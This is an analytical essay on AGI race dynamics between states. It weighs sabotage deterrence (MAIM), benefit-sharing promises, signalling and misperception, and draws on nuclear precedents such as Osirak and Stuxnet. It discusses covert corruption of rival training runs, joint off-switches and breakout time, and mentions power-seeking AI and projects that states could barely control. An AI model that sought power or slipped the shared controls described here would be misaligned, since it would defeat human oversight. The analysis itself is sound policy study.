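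Fearon's article gives a more general reason for doubt. He thinks it far-fetched that two states would have much trouble with a pure problem of trust, since they could just talk to each other. If Washington and Beijing both saw the payoffs as Katzke and Futerman do, a few frank meetings might solve the problem. They are still competing, which suggests that at least one of them doesn't believe superintelligence is near or doesn't think winning would be so dangerous.

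Better safety research could make that second belief more common. In the RAND model, a country that puts the cost of acceleration at 40 has reason to hold back if its rival does. If researchers convince it that they can control AGI, and its estimate falls to 10, it should accelerate whatever its rival does. Progress on controlling AI would make a race less likely to end in disaster, but it would also remove one of the main reasons not to race. Restraint would then depend much more on whether countries could trust the winner to share.

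## How each approach fails when states misread each other

Real governments know much less than the players in most bargaining models. A government worried about a rival's AGI project may misjudge how advanced the project is, what the rival wants to do with it, or whether the rival would carry out a threat or keep a promise.

Progress is hard to judge partly because civilian and military AI look similar. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector who visits a nuclear power station learns little about the country's other weapons, but one who studies an AI system closely enough to determine its purpose may also learn valuable military and commercial secrets, so governments will keep inspectors out. Rivals can also overestimate progress. Mueller points out that AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate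 what AGI will do, since this attracts investment.

States can easily misread each other's intentions when companies do most of the AI development. A commercial project can look like a government's bid for dominance even if the government has little to do with it. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any human at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research cited by Patell and Guest.

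Misjudging a rival's resolve can make a threat useless. The political scientist Robert Jervis observes in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) that deterrence can fail if the two sides disagree about how much a punishment would hurt or how likely it is. Occasionally the target welcomes the punishment. A threat against a country's data centres, for example, might help its hawks win a bigger budget and more secrecy. Mueller adds that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out threats in the past decade, so a rival might dismiss a serious warning.

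A rival can also trust a false promise or reject a sincere one. Mueller warns that a suspicious government can nearly always find some action or remark that fits its suspicions. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, also counts mistakes about third states as misperceptions. For example, Washington and Beijing could understand each other and still be wrong about what Russia would do.

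Understanding AI better doesn't necessarily make war less likely. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* found that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring a decisive and lasting advantage. The newsletter Import AI points out that this puts government advisers in an awkward position, because if AGI really would bring such an advantage, explaining this to officials could make them more willing to attack.

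### Frightened rivals and aggressive ones

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) contrasts two explanations of how wars start. In the spiral model, two states that mainly want security mistake each other for aggressors. Each arms or makes threats to protect itself, which frightens the other into doing the same. In the deterrence model, one state really is an aggressor. It takes concessions as weakness and keeps pushing until it starts a war it didn't expect. The First World War is the usual example of a spiral, and the Second World War of failed deterrence.

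These models imply opposite policies. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare notes that carrots and sticks sometimes both work and sometimes both fail, but that often one works while the other makes things worse. MAIM suits a rival that will seek dominance unless someone stops it, while a promised share suits one that is racing because it is afraid. A government that threatens a frightened rival may cause it to hide its data centres and speed up, and one that offers computing power to an aggressive rival may help it carry out the attack the offer was meant to prevent.

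A rival's response may not show whether it is aggressive or frightened. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat hardened defences and a refusal to talk as evidence of bad intentions, but a frightened state might respond the same way after sabotage of its data centres. A government that took this response as proof of aggression would threaten the rival more, and so provoke more of the same behaviour.

Better information would not prevent every spiral. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds itself, and notes that one kind begins when a state knowingly protects itself in a way that also threatens others. For example, a government could understand that burying its data centres would alarm its rivals and still decide that the protection was worth it.

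### False alarms and false promises

Even fairly good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 suspect AI projects are real bids, and intelligence agencies detect 80% of these but also raise the alarm about 15% of the innocent projects. They would raise 80 correct alarms and 135 false ones, so only about 37% of alarms would be correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 projects were real bids, about 10% of alarms would be correct.

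A government might attack a rival's AGI project even if the project is probably innocent. Suppose that the government would suffer 100 units of harm if the rival's bid succeeded, and that an attack would certainly stop the bid but bring 20 units of harm. If there is a 37% chance that the alarm is real, ignoring it leads to 37 units of harm on average, so the government does better to attack unless it expects an attack to bring more than 37. If it underestimates its rival's resolve to retaliate, it may expect 20 units of harm when the true figure is 60, which would make attacking the worse choice. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, but governments may attack on weaker evidence.

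Promises have a similar problem. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 leaders who promise to share are sincere. A follower checks their records, laws and what they have already delivered, and 90% of the sincere leaders pass, along with 30% of the others. The follower then trusts 630 sincere promises and 90 false ones, so 12.5% of the promises it trusts are false. It also rejects 70 sincere promises. If only 300 of the 1,000 leaders were sincere, about 44% of the trusted promises would be false.

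All these rates are invented, so they don't show that promises are more reliable than alarms. The consequences of a mistake are easier to compare. An attack on an innocent project does immediate damage and may start a war. If the two governments avoid war, the victim can rebuild its data centre and the attacker can pay compensation. A false promise may do no visible harm for years, but once the leader has a decisive advantage, the follower may have no way to recover. A government that fears nuclear war above all should be more afraid of false alarms, while one that thinks domination would be permanent and as bad as a war has just as much reason to fear a false promise.

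### How a leader could signal restraint

Patell and Guest's signalling game in *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026) shows why a leader's sincerity is so hard to prove. Only the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It sends a signal, and the follower decides whether to attack. If the follower does not attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

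If the leader exploits its advantage, the follower loses more than it would in a war. An aggressive leader gains from doing this, minus any penalty, but a restrained leader gains nothing. If the leader holds back, both sides receive a payoff of zero.

Suppose each side loses 20 in a war, and that if the leader dominates, the follower loses 100 and an aggressive leader gains 80. If the follower would attack a leader that made no promise, an aggressive leader would lose 20 by staying silent, so it does better to make the same promise as a restrained leader. The follower then waits, and the aggressive leader can break the promise if it gains by doing so, or keep it if the penalty is too high. Cheap talk, meaning statements that a state loses nothing by making, fails because an aggressive leader can say everything a restrained one would say.

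A penalty of at least 80 for breaking the promise solves the problem without revealing which kind of leader the follower faces. The follower doesn't need to know, because both kinds make the promise and keep it. The promise would distinguish the two kinds only if an aggressive leader preferred fighting now to holding an advantage it couldn't use, perhaps because it expected the follower to catch up. The penalty would then have to be at least 100, enough to make breaking the promise no better than war.

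Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal:

| Signal | When the leader pays | Does it reassure the follower? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public promise | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Yes, if the cost is at least as large as the gain from domination |
| Sunk cost, such as money spent now to show good faith | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment cost, such as the upkeep of a programme | Later, whatever it does | No |
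| Reducible cost, such as assets in escrow | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Yes, if the cost is at least as large as the gain from domination |

Sunk and installment costs fail because they are the same whether or not the leader keeps its promise.

Talking is still useful because years of meetings give a rival some evidence about what officials want, and regular contact can show whether those aims are changing. The leader may also learn whether a rival believes its commitments or is considering an attack, which it might otherwise discover too late.

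Signals meant to reassure can also backfire. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could strengthen congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, and promise to use such weapons only in response to aggression. These measures might reassure a foreign government, or they might lead it to conclude that the weapons were nearly ready.

A sincere leader may also change their mind later, or lose office to someone more aggressive. Patell and Guest show that the follower should wait only if the chance of exploitation is no greater than the cost of war divided by the loss from domination. With the costs above, that limit is 20%. A promise that has passed the earlier checks is false 12.5% of the time, so the follower waits. But if a tenth of the 630 sincere leaders later turn aggressive, the chance of exploitation rises to about 21%, and the follower attacks.

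### Building trust with smaller steps

The political scientist Andrew Kydd has a more hopeful model, which Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain and test in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. In it, two states interact twice, first over something minor and then over something more important. Each is either benign or hostile, and neither knows which the other is. A benign state would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, while a hostile state would rather exploit it.

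The first round builds trust if its stakes are high enough that a hostile state won't cooperate just to exploit its partner in the second round, but low enough that a benign state will risk cooperating. Only benign states then cooperate, so they can recognise each other. Kydd finds that such stakes always exist, however little the states trust each other at first.

Yoder and Haynes illustrate the model with simple payoffs. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting its partner, and a hostile state gets the reverse. Either kind gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if its partner exploits it. If each state thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is benign, the first round must be worth between 40% and 67% as much as the second. At 10%, the range shrinks to between 20% and 25%. Very suspicious states can therefore still build trust, but only a narrow range of first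 steps will work.

This is a serious difficulty for AGI because the second round could put world domination at stake. Even at 10% trust, the leader would first have to risk something worth a fifth as much, and few steps available today put that much at risk. Yoder and Haynes note that in later models reassurance is still possible when power is shifting, so the problem may not be hopeless.

The model also suggests that a leader should give up something that mainly an aggressor would want, such as an offensive weapon or an easy opportunity to expand.

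Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them students, play the game for small sums. Medium stakes built trust best, as Kydd predicted. But when initial trust was low, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at medium stakes.

### Whether ambiguity helps

Hendrycks and Khoja say that ambiguity "can be an asset" in deterrence. They would start with somewhat vague red lines and clarify them through continuing talks, but they reject "AGI" as too empty a threshold. Mueller argues that vagueness can help because a rival that knows exactly where a red line is can safely go right up to it, while one that is unsure may stay well away.

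Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks uncertainty about rivals' abilities, intentions and red lines is the main danger on the way to AGI. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's red lines and went through repeated crises, including those over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

These views conflict less than they seem to. A government can be vague about exactly how it would respond to a bid for dominance while being open about its own AI projects. The vagueness may make its rival more cautious, and the openness gives the rival less reason to panic. Secrecy about the projects themselves is much harder to defend under MAIM, because it produces false alarms. (The race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's ability, points the other way, but its teams can't attack each other.)

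Vague red lines work best on cautious governments and are least likely to work on optimistic ones, which are more worrying. Suppose a government would sabotage any project that automated 70% of its AI research, but has only said that it would not tolerate "substantial" automation. A cautious rival might stop at 40%, but an optimistic one might go to 80% and provoke an attack that a precise warning would have prevented.

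Kreps suggests that a faster race could be safer because it would shorten the confusing period before AGI, but only if governments could see one another's test results and the scale of their training runs. She admits that a state that shares this information while its rival keeps its own secret may put itself at a disadvantage. A faster race would also leave states less time to discover that an alarm was false.

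### Waiting, and steps that states can undo

Delay makes false alarms less dangerous if a government uses it to check again. Suppose the government in the earlier example attacks only if a second, equally accurate check also raises the alarm. Of the 1,000 suspect projects, it attacks about 20 innocent ones instead of 135, and 64 real bids instead of 80. About 76% of its attacks are now justified, compared with 37% with a single check.

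The second check helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first's. It helps far less if both rely on the same sources or assumptions, which was part of the problem with American intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. Waiting also gives real bids time to succeed. With the same losses as before (20 from an attack and 100 from a successful bid), waiting is worthwhile unless it lets more than about a fifth of those 64 bids succeed before the attack. If an intelligence recursion takes months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a government may have time for several checks, but if it takes a few weeks, there may not be time for even one.

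Reversible sabotage is also safer, because a government that shuts down an innocent project for a week through a joint off-switch can turn it back on and apologise, whereas it can't undo a missile strike. Covert sabotage is harder to correct, because the attacker would have to admit to it. Covert sabotage also creates a new kind of false alarm. Fearon notes that when a military system fails, its owner may not know whether an enemy cyberattack or its own mistake is to blame. He thinks this could slightly favour peace by making complex operations look riskier. But under MAIM, a developer whose training run failed because of an ordinary bug might suspect an attack and retaliate.

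Reversible steps, such as the phased agreements described earlier, make promises safer in a similar way. The automatic penalties that Patell and Guest describe could also be temporary, locking a leader's data centres or weapons for a set period instead of destroying them. Patell and Guest compare these penalties with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar vote could undo a penalty imposed by mistake, but a dominant leader might use it to escape a deserved one.

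Mistakes are more likely to make promises fail as AGI gets closer and the follower loses its chance of catching up. Sabotage can go badly wrong at any stage, because one mistaken attack may start a war. When AGI is close, a government has the least time to check an alarm and the strongest reason to act on it.

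## Whether promises and threats help or undermine each other

A government can combine promises and threats. China could threaten to sabotage an American bid for dominance and also accept a share of what American AI earns. That bargain would contain two promises, an American one to share the benefits and a Chinese one not to attack the United States if it does not seek dominance. China's ability to sabotage gives Washington a reason to keep its promise but makes Beijing's promise harder to believe.

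### The promise inside a threat

The threat "one more step and I shoot" gives listeners a reason to stop only if they believe that stopping will prevent the shot. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in 1966, but Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, complain that later scholars who studied threats largely forgot the promise not to shoot if the listener stops.

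Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this implied promise coercive assurance. It differs from a reward because the target gets nothing new, and from ordinary reassurance ("I mean you no harm") because the state making the threat does mean harm if the target refuses. Pauly thinks weak assurances help explain why American threats have worked only 18% to 31% of the time, depending on how one counts. Governments may also make threats mainly in hard cases, which would lower the success rate whatever they promised.

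Ransomware shows what happens when the assurance is missing. In May 2017 the WannaCry virus locked the files on 230,000 computers, and the hackers demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. Many victims doubted that paying would recover anything. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the last chapter of Pauly's book, only about 300 had paid after a week. (Some presumably had backups.)

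A stronger threat can be less effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader gets 100 if its bid for dominance succeeds, 50 if it stops and its rivals leave it alone, and 20 if they sabotage its AI industry, whether or not it has stopped. If sabotage works 80% of the time, pressing on is worth 36 on average. If the leader also sees a 30% chance that its rivals will sabotage it after it stops, stopping is worth 41, so it stops. Now suppose the rivals recruit more spies and plant more malicious code. This raises their chance of success to 90%, but it also convinces the leader that stopping would still leave an 80% chance of sabotage. Pressing on is now worth 28 and stopping is worth 26, so the leader presses on.

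Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma. Cebul and colleagues found some evidence for it in a March 2018 survey experiment with 1,028 Americans. Participants read about a future crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some read that China was militarily superior in the region, and others that the United States was. Some also read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

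Chinese superiority made the threat more believable, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and made the assurance less believable, by about 0.2 points. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by about a third of a point and had no clear effect on belief in the threat. The record also made participants about 13% less willing to resist. The participants were members of the public reading about islands, and leaders deciding about superintelligence may respond very differently. Still, the result suggests that a state can make its assurances more believable without weakening its threats.

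The dilemma may be milder for AGI than in most of the cases that worry these scholars, where a very strong state threatens a weak one. Under MAIM, the state making the threat is usually behind in the race to AGI. It has more to fear from retaliation if it attacks a leader that has complied, and it will still need a good reputation afterward, whereas a leader with a decisive advantage might not.

### Why a state that complied might still be attacked

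Pauly gives three main reasons why targets fear punishment even if they comply, and all of them apply to AI sabotage.

A state may use the same threat to back several demands. If China might attack American data centres over Taiwan or trade as well as over superintelligence, giving up superintelligence doesn't make the data centres safe. The remedy is to threaten AI sabotage only in response to a few specific AI activities.

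Other states may attack on their own, so the United States could satisfy China and still be sabotaged by Russia. Covert attacks make this problem worse, because the victim can't tell who has broken a promise. Even if a threat can work without attribution, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, an assurance is much weaker when attacks can't be traced. A state could promise restraint, keep corrupting its rival's training runs, and let the rival blame a bug.

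Complying may also reveal something that makes matters worse. A country that opened its data centres might show that its AI was further ahead than anyone suspected. Pauly suggests that the threatening state share what it already knows, so the target can see how little complying would reveal. The AI-assisted inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose could help, because they might reveal only whether a site was building forbidden models.

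Benefits don't remove these fears. Pauly argues that side payments fail to address the reasons for suspicion, and *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* argues from the Cuban missile crisis that assurances can matter more than side payments. In 1962 John F. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. Evidence from Russian archives suggests that Nikita Khrushchev was already preparing to accept the non-invasion pledge without the missile trade. The chapter concedes that this is a minority view. If it is right, a believable Chinese promise not to sabotage civilian AI could matter more to Washington than most benefits Beijing could offer.

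Japan in 1941 is the opposite case. In the political scientist Dale Copeland's account, which the chapter follows, Japan offered concessions in August to end the American oil embargo, and Franklin Roosevelt responded with two more conditions. After further talks in November, the Americans made ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that no concession would end the embargo, and they chose war.

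Not every threat needs an explicit assurance. Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, model both and find threats useful in a wide range of disputes because they help a state get a better deal. Assurances are necessary only when war would happen without them, because power is shifting or the parties see too little value in a compromise. A race to AGI could easily meet both conditions. Cebul and colleagues note that leaders in the model keep public assurances because their citizens punish them for breaking one. Leaders who break an assurance through covert sabotage would largely avoid that penalty, because their citizens are unlikely to hear about it.

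### Vulnerability as collateral

The leader's promise to share has the opposite problem, becoming less believable as the leader grows stronger, because nobody can punish the leader for breaking it. If rivals could still shut down the leader's AI, however, that vulnerability would serve as collateral, because the leader would risk losing its AI if it stopped sharing.

In the earlier bargaining example, the leader promised 30 out of 100, and a penalty of 10 was too small to make it keep that promise. Suppose its rivals now hold a joint off-switch, and the leader would lose 60 in a shutdown. It then has reason to keep the promise if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that they could and would use the switch.

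Too much collateral lets rivals demand more than they agreed to. If the leader thinks the switch is 90% certain to work and that its rivals are willing to use it, the rivals could demand up to 54 instead of the agreed 30. Sharing benefits gives the leader some protection, because a rival that shut down the AI would lose its own share of the income. If the leader stops paying, the rival no longer has that reason to hold back. The best argument for combining the two approaches is that benefit sharing can supply some of the assurance that a threat of sabotage lacks, while the leader's vulnerability to sabotage can make its promise of benefits more believable.

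A state leading in AGI development could keep paying its rivals while secretly preparing to dominate everyone, or while running a project it could barely control. The rivals would then have to give up income to act on an uncertain warning, which could make them hesitate to sabotage the project. An agreement could let payments continue for a few months during a shutdown, perhaps from a reserve held abroad, but rivals would then also lose less money from a frivolous shutdown.

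Hendrycks and colleagues reason similarly about distributing wealth within a country. They warn that a government that shares wealth can later stop, and suggest giving each citizen a key to a portion of computing power that only that citizen can activate or lease. Citizens could then withhold this computing power, as workers can now withhold their labour. A foreign government that controlled part of the leader's computing power would have similar leverage.

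Shared data centres work as collateral only while the leader needs them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and hardware to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. A leader could then leave the shared sites and their off-switches and continue elsewhere. The collateral would last longer if states also limited or dismantled computing infrastructure outside the agreement. Barnett and Scher consider such limits as a way to make sabotage deterrence more stable.

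### Where they conflict, and what design can fix

Preparing to sabotage a rival looks hostile. A state that wants to be able to act quickly has to recruit insiders and break into computer systems in peacetime. If the rival finds the malicious code, it can't tell whether the code is meant for an emergency or an imminent attack. A joint off-switch would reduce this conflict between promises and threats, because states would no longer need a secret way to stop each other. Barnett and Scher ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like. Some conflict would remain, because states would probably keep some secret access in case the agreed switch failed.

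What the threat demands also matters. Pauly's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* argues that reassurance complements deterrence, while compellence, which means forcing a state to do something such as give up weapons, can undermine it. Threatening to sabotage an intelligence recursion if one begins is deterrence. Using the same threat to make a rival open its data centres, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, is closer to compellence. It might be safer to offer benefits in return for inspections and threaten sabotage only if a recursion begins.

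Sharing computing power can strengthen an attacker. Barnett and Scher emphasise breakout time, the time a country would need to secretly advance beyond the permitted level of AI. Suppose a forbidden training run would take a country two years on its own chips, and its rivals need ten months to discover and stop it. If shared chips triple the country's computing power, the run takes eight months and finishes before the rivals can stop it.

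Promising benefits other than chips can remove most of this conflict. If a country insists on having the hardware, it could be given chips of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues describe, which would connect only to approved chips or need authorisation to switch from running models to training them. They don't expect such controls to be perfect, and the recipient might see them as a way to restrain it.

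Promised benefits can also reward threats. The political scientist Tristan Volpe, whose work Pauly summarises, explains how countries extract concessions by getting close enough to building a nuclear weapon to worry others, but not so close that nobody believes they will stop. A government that saw China rewarded for leaving American AI alone might start its own AGI project, or invest in sabotage, to get benefits in return for holding back.

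Under a fixed formula, like the one in MacAskill's proposed consortium, a country can't increase its payment by becoming more dangerous. But because the formula ignores how dangerous a country is, it also gives China far too little for what it would give up. Any payment large enough to satisfy a dangerous rival shows other countries that they could gain by becoming dangerous too. Paying in instalments, and only for restraint that inspectors can confirm, would limit this problem, but no design seems able to remove it completely.

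### How secure an AI project should be

A joint project seems to need much stronger security than MAIM allows. Under MAIM, rivals must be able to see what a project is doing and disrupt it. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore protect models against terrorists and disloyal employees but not against the most capable governments. They think stronger protection would take years and do a lot of damage. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals. Excluding them would drive talent abroad, and moving everyone else to an isolated site would alarm rivals.

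A consortium needs much more protection, because its members agree that none of them will control the best AI alone, and one stolen copy of the model weights could end that arrangement. A country outside the consortium, or a member planning to leave, would be especially tempted to steal them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a security scale, while resisting well-resourced states requires level four or five, and that no quick fix would close the gap.

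Part of the conflict disappears if rivals can monitor and stop a project without being able to copy it. A joint project could guard its weights closely while letting inspectors see how much computing power it was using and letting several governments turn it off.

Covert sabotage usually requires the same access as theft. A hacker who can corrupt a training run can often steal the model too, so good security against theft also prevents the less escalatory forms of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone. Inspections and a working off-switch would therefore have to be in place before security improved. If security came first, rivals could no longer monitor the project and could stop it only by bombing it.

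### Threat first, promise first, or both together

States could combine the two approaches in any of three orders, and each relies on verification differently.

| Order | What states must be able to check early on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threat first | Whether a rival is seeking dominance, and whether it has stopped | The rival may hide or harden its project before talks begin |
| Promise first | Whether the leader is delivering, and whether it has a secret project | Little enforces the promise |
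| Both together | All of these, and whether covert sabotage has stopped | States must agree on a great deal before they are protected |

Hendrycks and colleagues put the threat first. In their account, a standoff gives states time to grow richer and improve their relations. Several governments supervise a slow intelligence recursion only after that, with little tolerance for risk and "negotiated benefit-sharing". This order can start with ordinary espionage, which is an advantage if AGI is close. But espionage soon isn't enough, because a state gains nothing by stopping unless it can prove that it has stopped.

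A threat without assurances may also produce only partial compliance. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work even though the United States had not tried to assure it. Pauly notes that the programme then moved underground and into activities that were easier to deny. An AI developer might do the same. Barnett and Scher add that states may run out of ways to sabotage each other as each side repairs its weaknesses, which would leave limited time to replace the standoff with an agreement.

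Putting the promise first avoids the appearance of extortion and lets the leader build a record of restraint. Its weakness is that the other side waits while the leader gets stronger, perhaps through a hidden project. A promise that depends on fear of resistance also lasts only as long as that fear. *Modeling threats and promises* (2023) gives the example of the Munich crisis of 1938, when Adolf Hitler called off a planned invasion of Czechoslovakia in return for part of its territory. It attributes the reversal to his new belief that Britain, France and the Czechs would fight. In 1939 he still preferred to avoid a general war, but that belief had changed and the peace didn't last.

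States could also introduce threats and promises together in small steps. For example, the leader might put one large data centre under a joint off-switch and begin modest payments, while its rival ended covert operations against a list of civilian sites. If both kept their word, they would add more sites and larger payments. The end of covert sabotage would be the hardest part to verify, since failed training runs often have innocent causes. Outside engineers could examine suspicious failures, although companies would worry about their secrets. This looks like the best order if states have several years, because neither side would have to trust the other fully at the start. If they have only months, it may be too slow, and only the threat could be ready in time.

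Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely mainly on cooperation and treat deterrence as a possible temporary support. They think deterrence could allow more time for safety research and negotiations, "insofar as it does not undermine cooperation". They are unsure whether it would reduce risk overall, because a crisis could become a nuclear war and a long standoff might encourage countries to build AI systems that seek power over their rivals. Deterrence also works only if governments already believe in it. But the cooperation they favour includes penalties as well as goodwill. If penalties make breaking a safety agreement worse than keeping it, careful developers no longer lose to careless ones.

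Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would rather have an international system that could halt dangerous AI development everywhere. They rate the risk of war as high under threats of sabotage and low under such a halt. In their agenda, they leave open how states could move from threats to a halt, but suggest benefit sharing and credible promises of non-aggression as possible ways. They also point out that the United States and China might convince each other that neither sought dominance and still rush toward superintelligence for the money. Sharing the profits could make this worse, because every government with a share would have a reason to want superintelligence sooner.

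## The record of sabotage and strikes against nuclear programmes

No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's AI project to stop a bid for dominance, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which a state targeted the nuclear facilities or materials of a country without nuclear weapons. Most were part of a war already under way. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway that they thought Germany needed for a bomb. The raid set production back by only a few months. Saboteurs later sank the ferry the Germans were using to move the heavy water to safety.

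Attacks in peacetime are much rarer, but they are closer to what MAIM threatens.

### The strike on China that never happened

President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb might be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how seriously his government considered preventing it. In April 1963 America's senior military officers listed options that included sabotage by commandos from Taiwan, a blockade, air raids and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. They thought open force was unrealistic unless the Soviet Union at least approved.

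Kennedy therefore sent an envoy to Moscow to ask whether the Soviets would act against China or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested and said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. Another American approach in September 1964 also failed.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the most careful study of whether to attack China's nuclear sites. He estimated that destroying the known sites would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He also thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, so stopping it wasn't worth the risk. That September President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided that a Chinese test would be better than an unprovoked American attack. China tested its first bomb a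 month later.

An attack might well have missed the most important target. The bomb used enriched uranium, which a plant at Lanzhou had been producing since January, though Robert Johnson thought the plant might never be finished. American analysts wrongly assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, and wrongly believed they had found a plutonium reactor at Baotou. A government trying to stop an AI project could similarly bomb the data centre it knew about and miss the one where the training was taking place.

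Burr and Richelson have little doubt that an attack on China's nuclear programme would have done far more harm than good. China didn't become more aggressive once it had the bomb, and having it may have hastened China's reconciliation with the United States. Restraint looks wise largely because Kennedy's worst fears were mistaken. Someone who expects superintelligence to give its owner permanent dominance could reply that a government that wrongly held back from attacking a rival's AGI project would have no chance to recover.

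### Osirak

Israel used something like MAIM's escalation ladder against Iraq. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* reports that Israeli agents set off explosions at a French factory in April 1979, damaging the cores of two reactors Iraq had ordered. They may also have murdered several engineers who worked for Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq continued the programme, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli jets destroyed the larger reactor, Osirak, before it began operating. The attack took less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

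Israel wanted to keep Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb, and American officials later credited the raid with ensuring that he had none when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter doubts this. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and estimates of how much the reactor could make in a year ranged from 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 (Israel). To make enough for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move heavy, radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times and hide this from visiting inspectors and the French technicians who worked there every day.

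After the raid Saddam freed an imprisoned physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, and told him that Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) goes further and concludes from Iraqi sources that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

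A strike can therefore destroy a lot of work and still bring a bomb closer. If a half-hearted programme is 15 years from a bomb and an attack destroys five years of work, it has 20 years of work left at its old pace. If the angry government then works twice as fast, it finishes in ten years. If it works only 20% faster, it needs almost 17, and the attack has delayed it. The leading AI companies are already working about as fast as they can, so sabotage might not speed them up as much as it did Iraq, but it could persuade a government to take over the work and spend much more on it.

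In what Reiter considers the best defence of the raid, Jeremy Tamsett argues that the change of technical route kept Iraq from having a bomb by 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq would probably have had no bomb by then anyway, because its scientists still hadn't worked out how to build the rest of the weapon. Neither claim can be tested, but even if Tamsett is right, ending the programme took a war and years of intrusive inspections.

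The raid also made inspections less useful. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, but the main nuclear work continued elsewhere. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021) describes the inspectors' shock when they discovered how much Iraq had done in secret.

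Israel faced few consequences for the attack. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not strike back at the time. It fired missiles at Israel's reactor during the 1991 war but missed. The UN Security Council condemned the raid, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, suspended technical assistance to Israel, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*.

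Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007 looks more successful. Syria bulldozed the ruins and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. Braut-Hegghammer suggests an explanation in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while one that has mastered the technology can replace what it loses and has a new reason to want a deterrent. Attacks on programmes between these stages have had mixed results. The United States and China have mastered most of what is needed to build frontier AI, so on this view they are among the targets that sabotage is least likely to stop for good.

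### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It was apparently meant to slow Iran's nuclear programme without starting a war. It attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to enrich it. The worm changed their speed so that some broke, while showing the operators normal readings.

In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant. Iran replaced them within months, and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. By late 2013 it had installed about twice as many centrifuges as before the attack. The worm probably slowed Iran's expansion, but by much less than its fame suggests.

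Iran didn't expel the inspectors, whose centrifuge counts made it possible to estimate the damage. American prosecutors later charged several Iranians with cyberattacks on US banks between 2011 and 2013. Many analysts regard those attacks as retaliation.

Stuxnet is the closest precedent for secretly corrupting an AI training run. Iranian engineers reportedly blamed the damage on bad parts or their own mistakes at first. This helped the operation last longer, but it also meant Stuxnet could not work as a warning.

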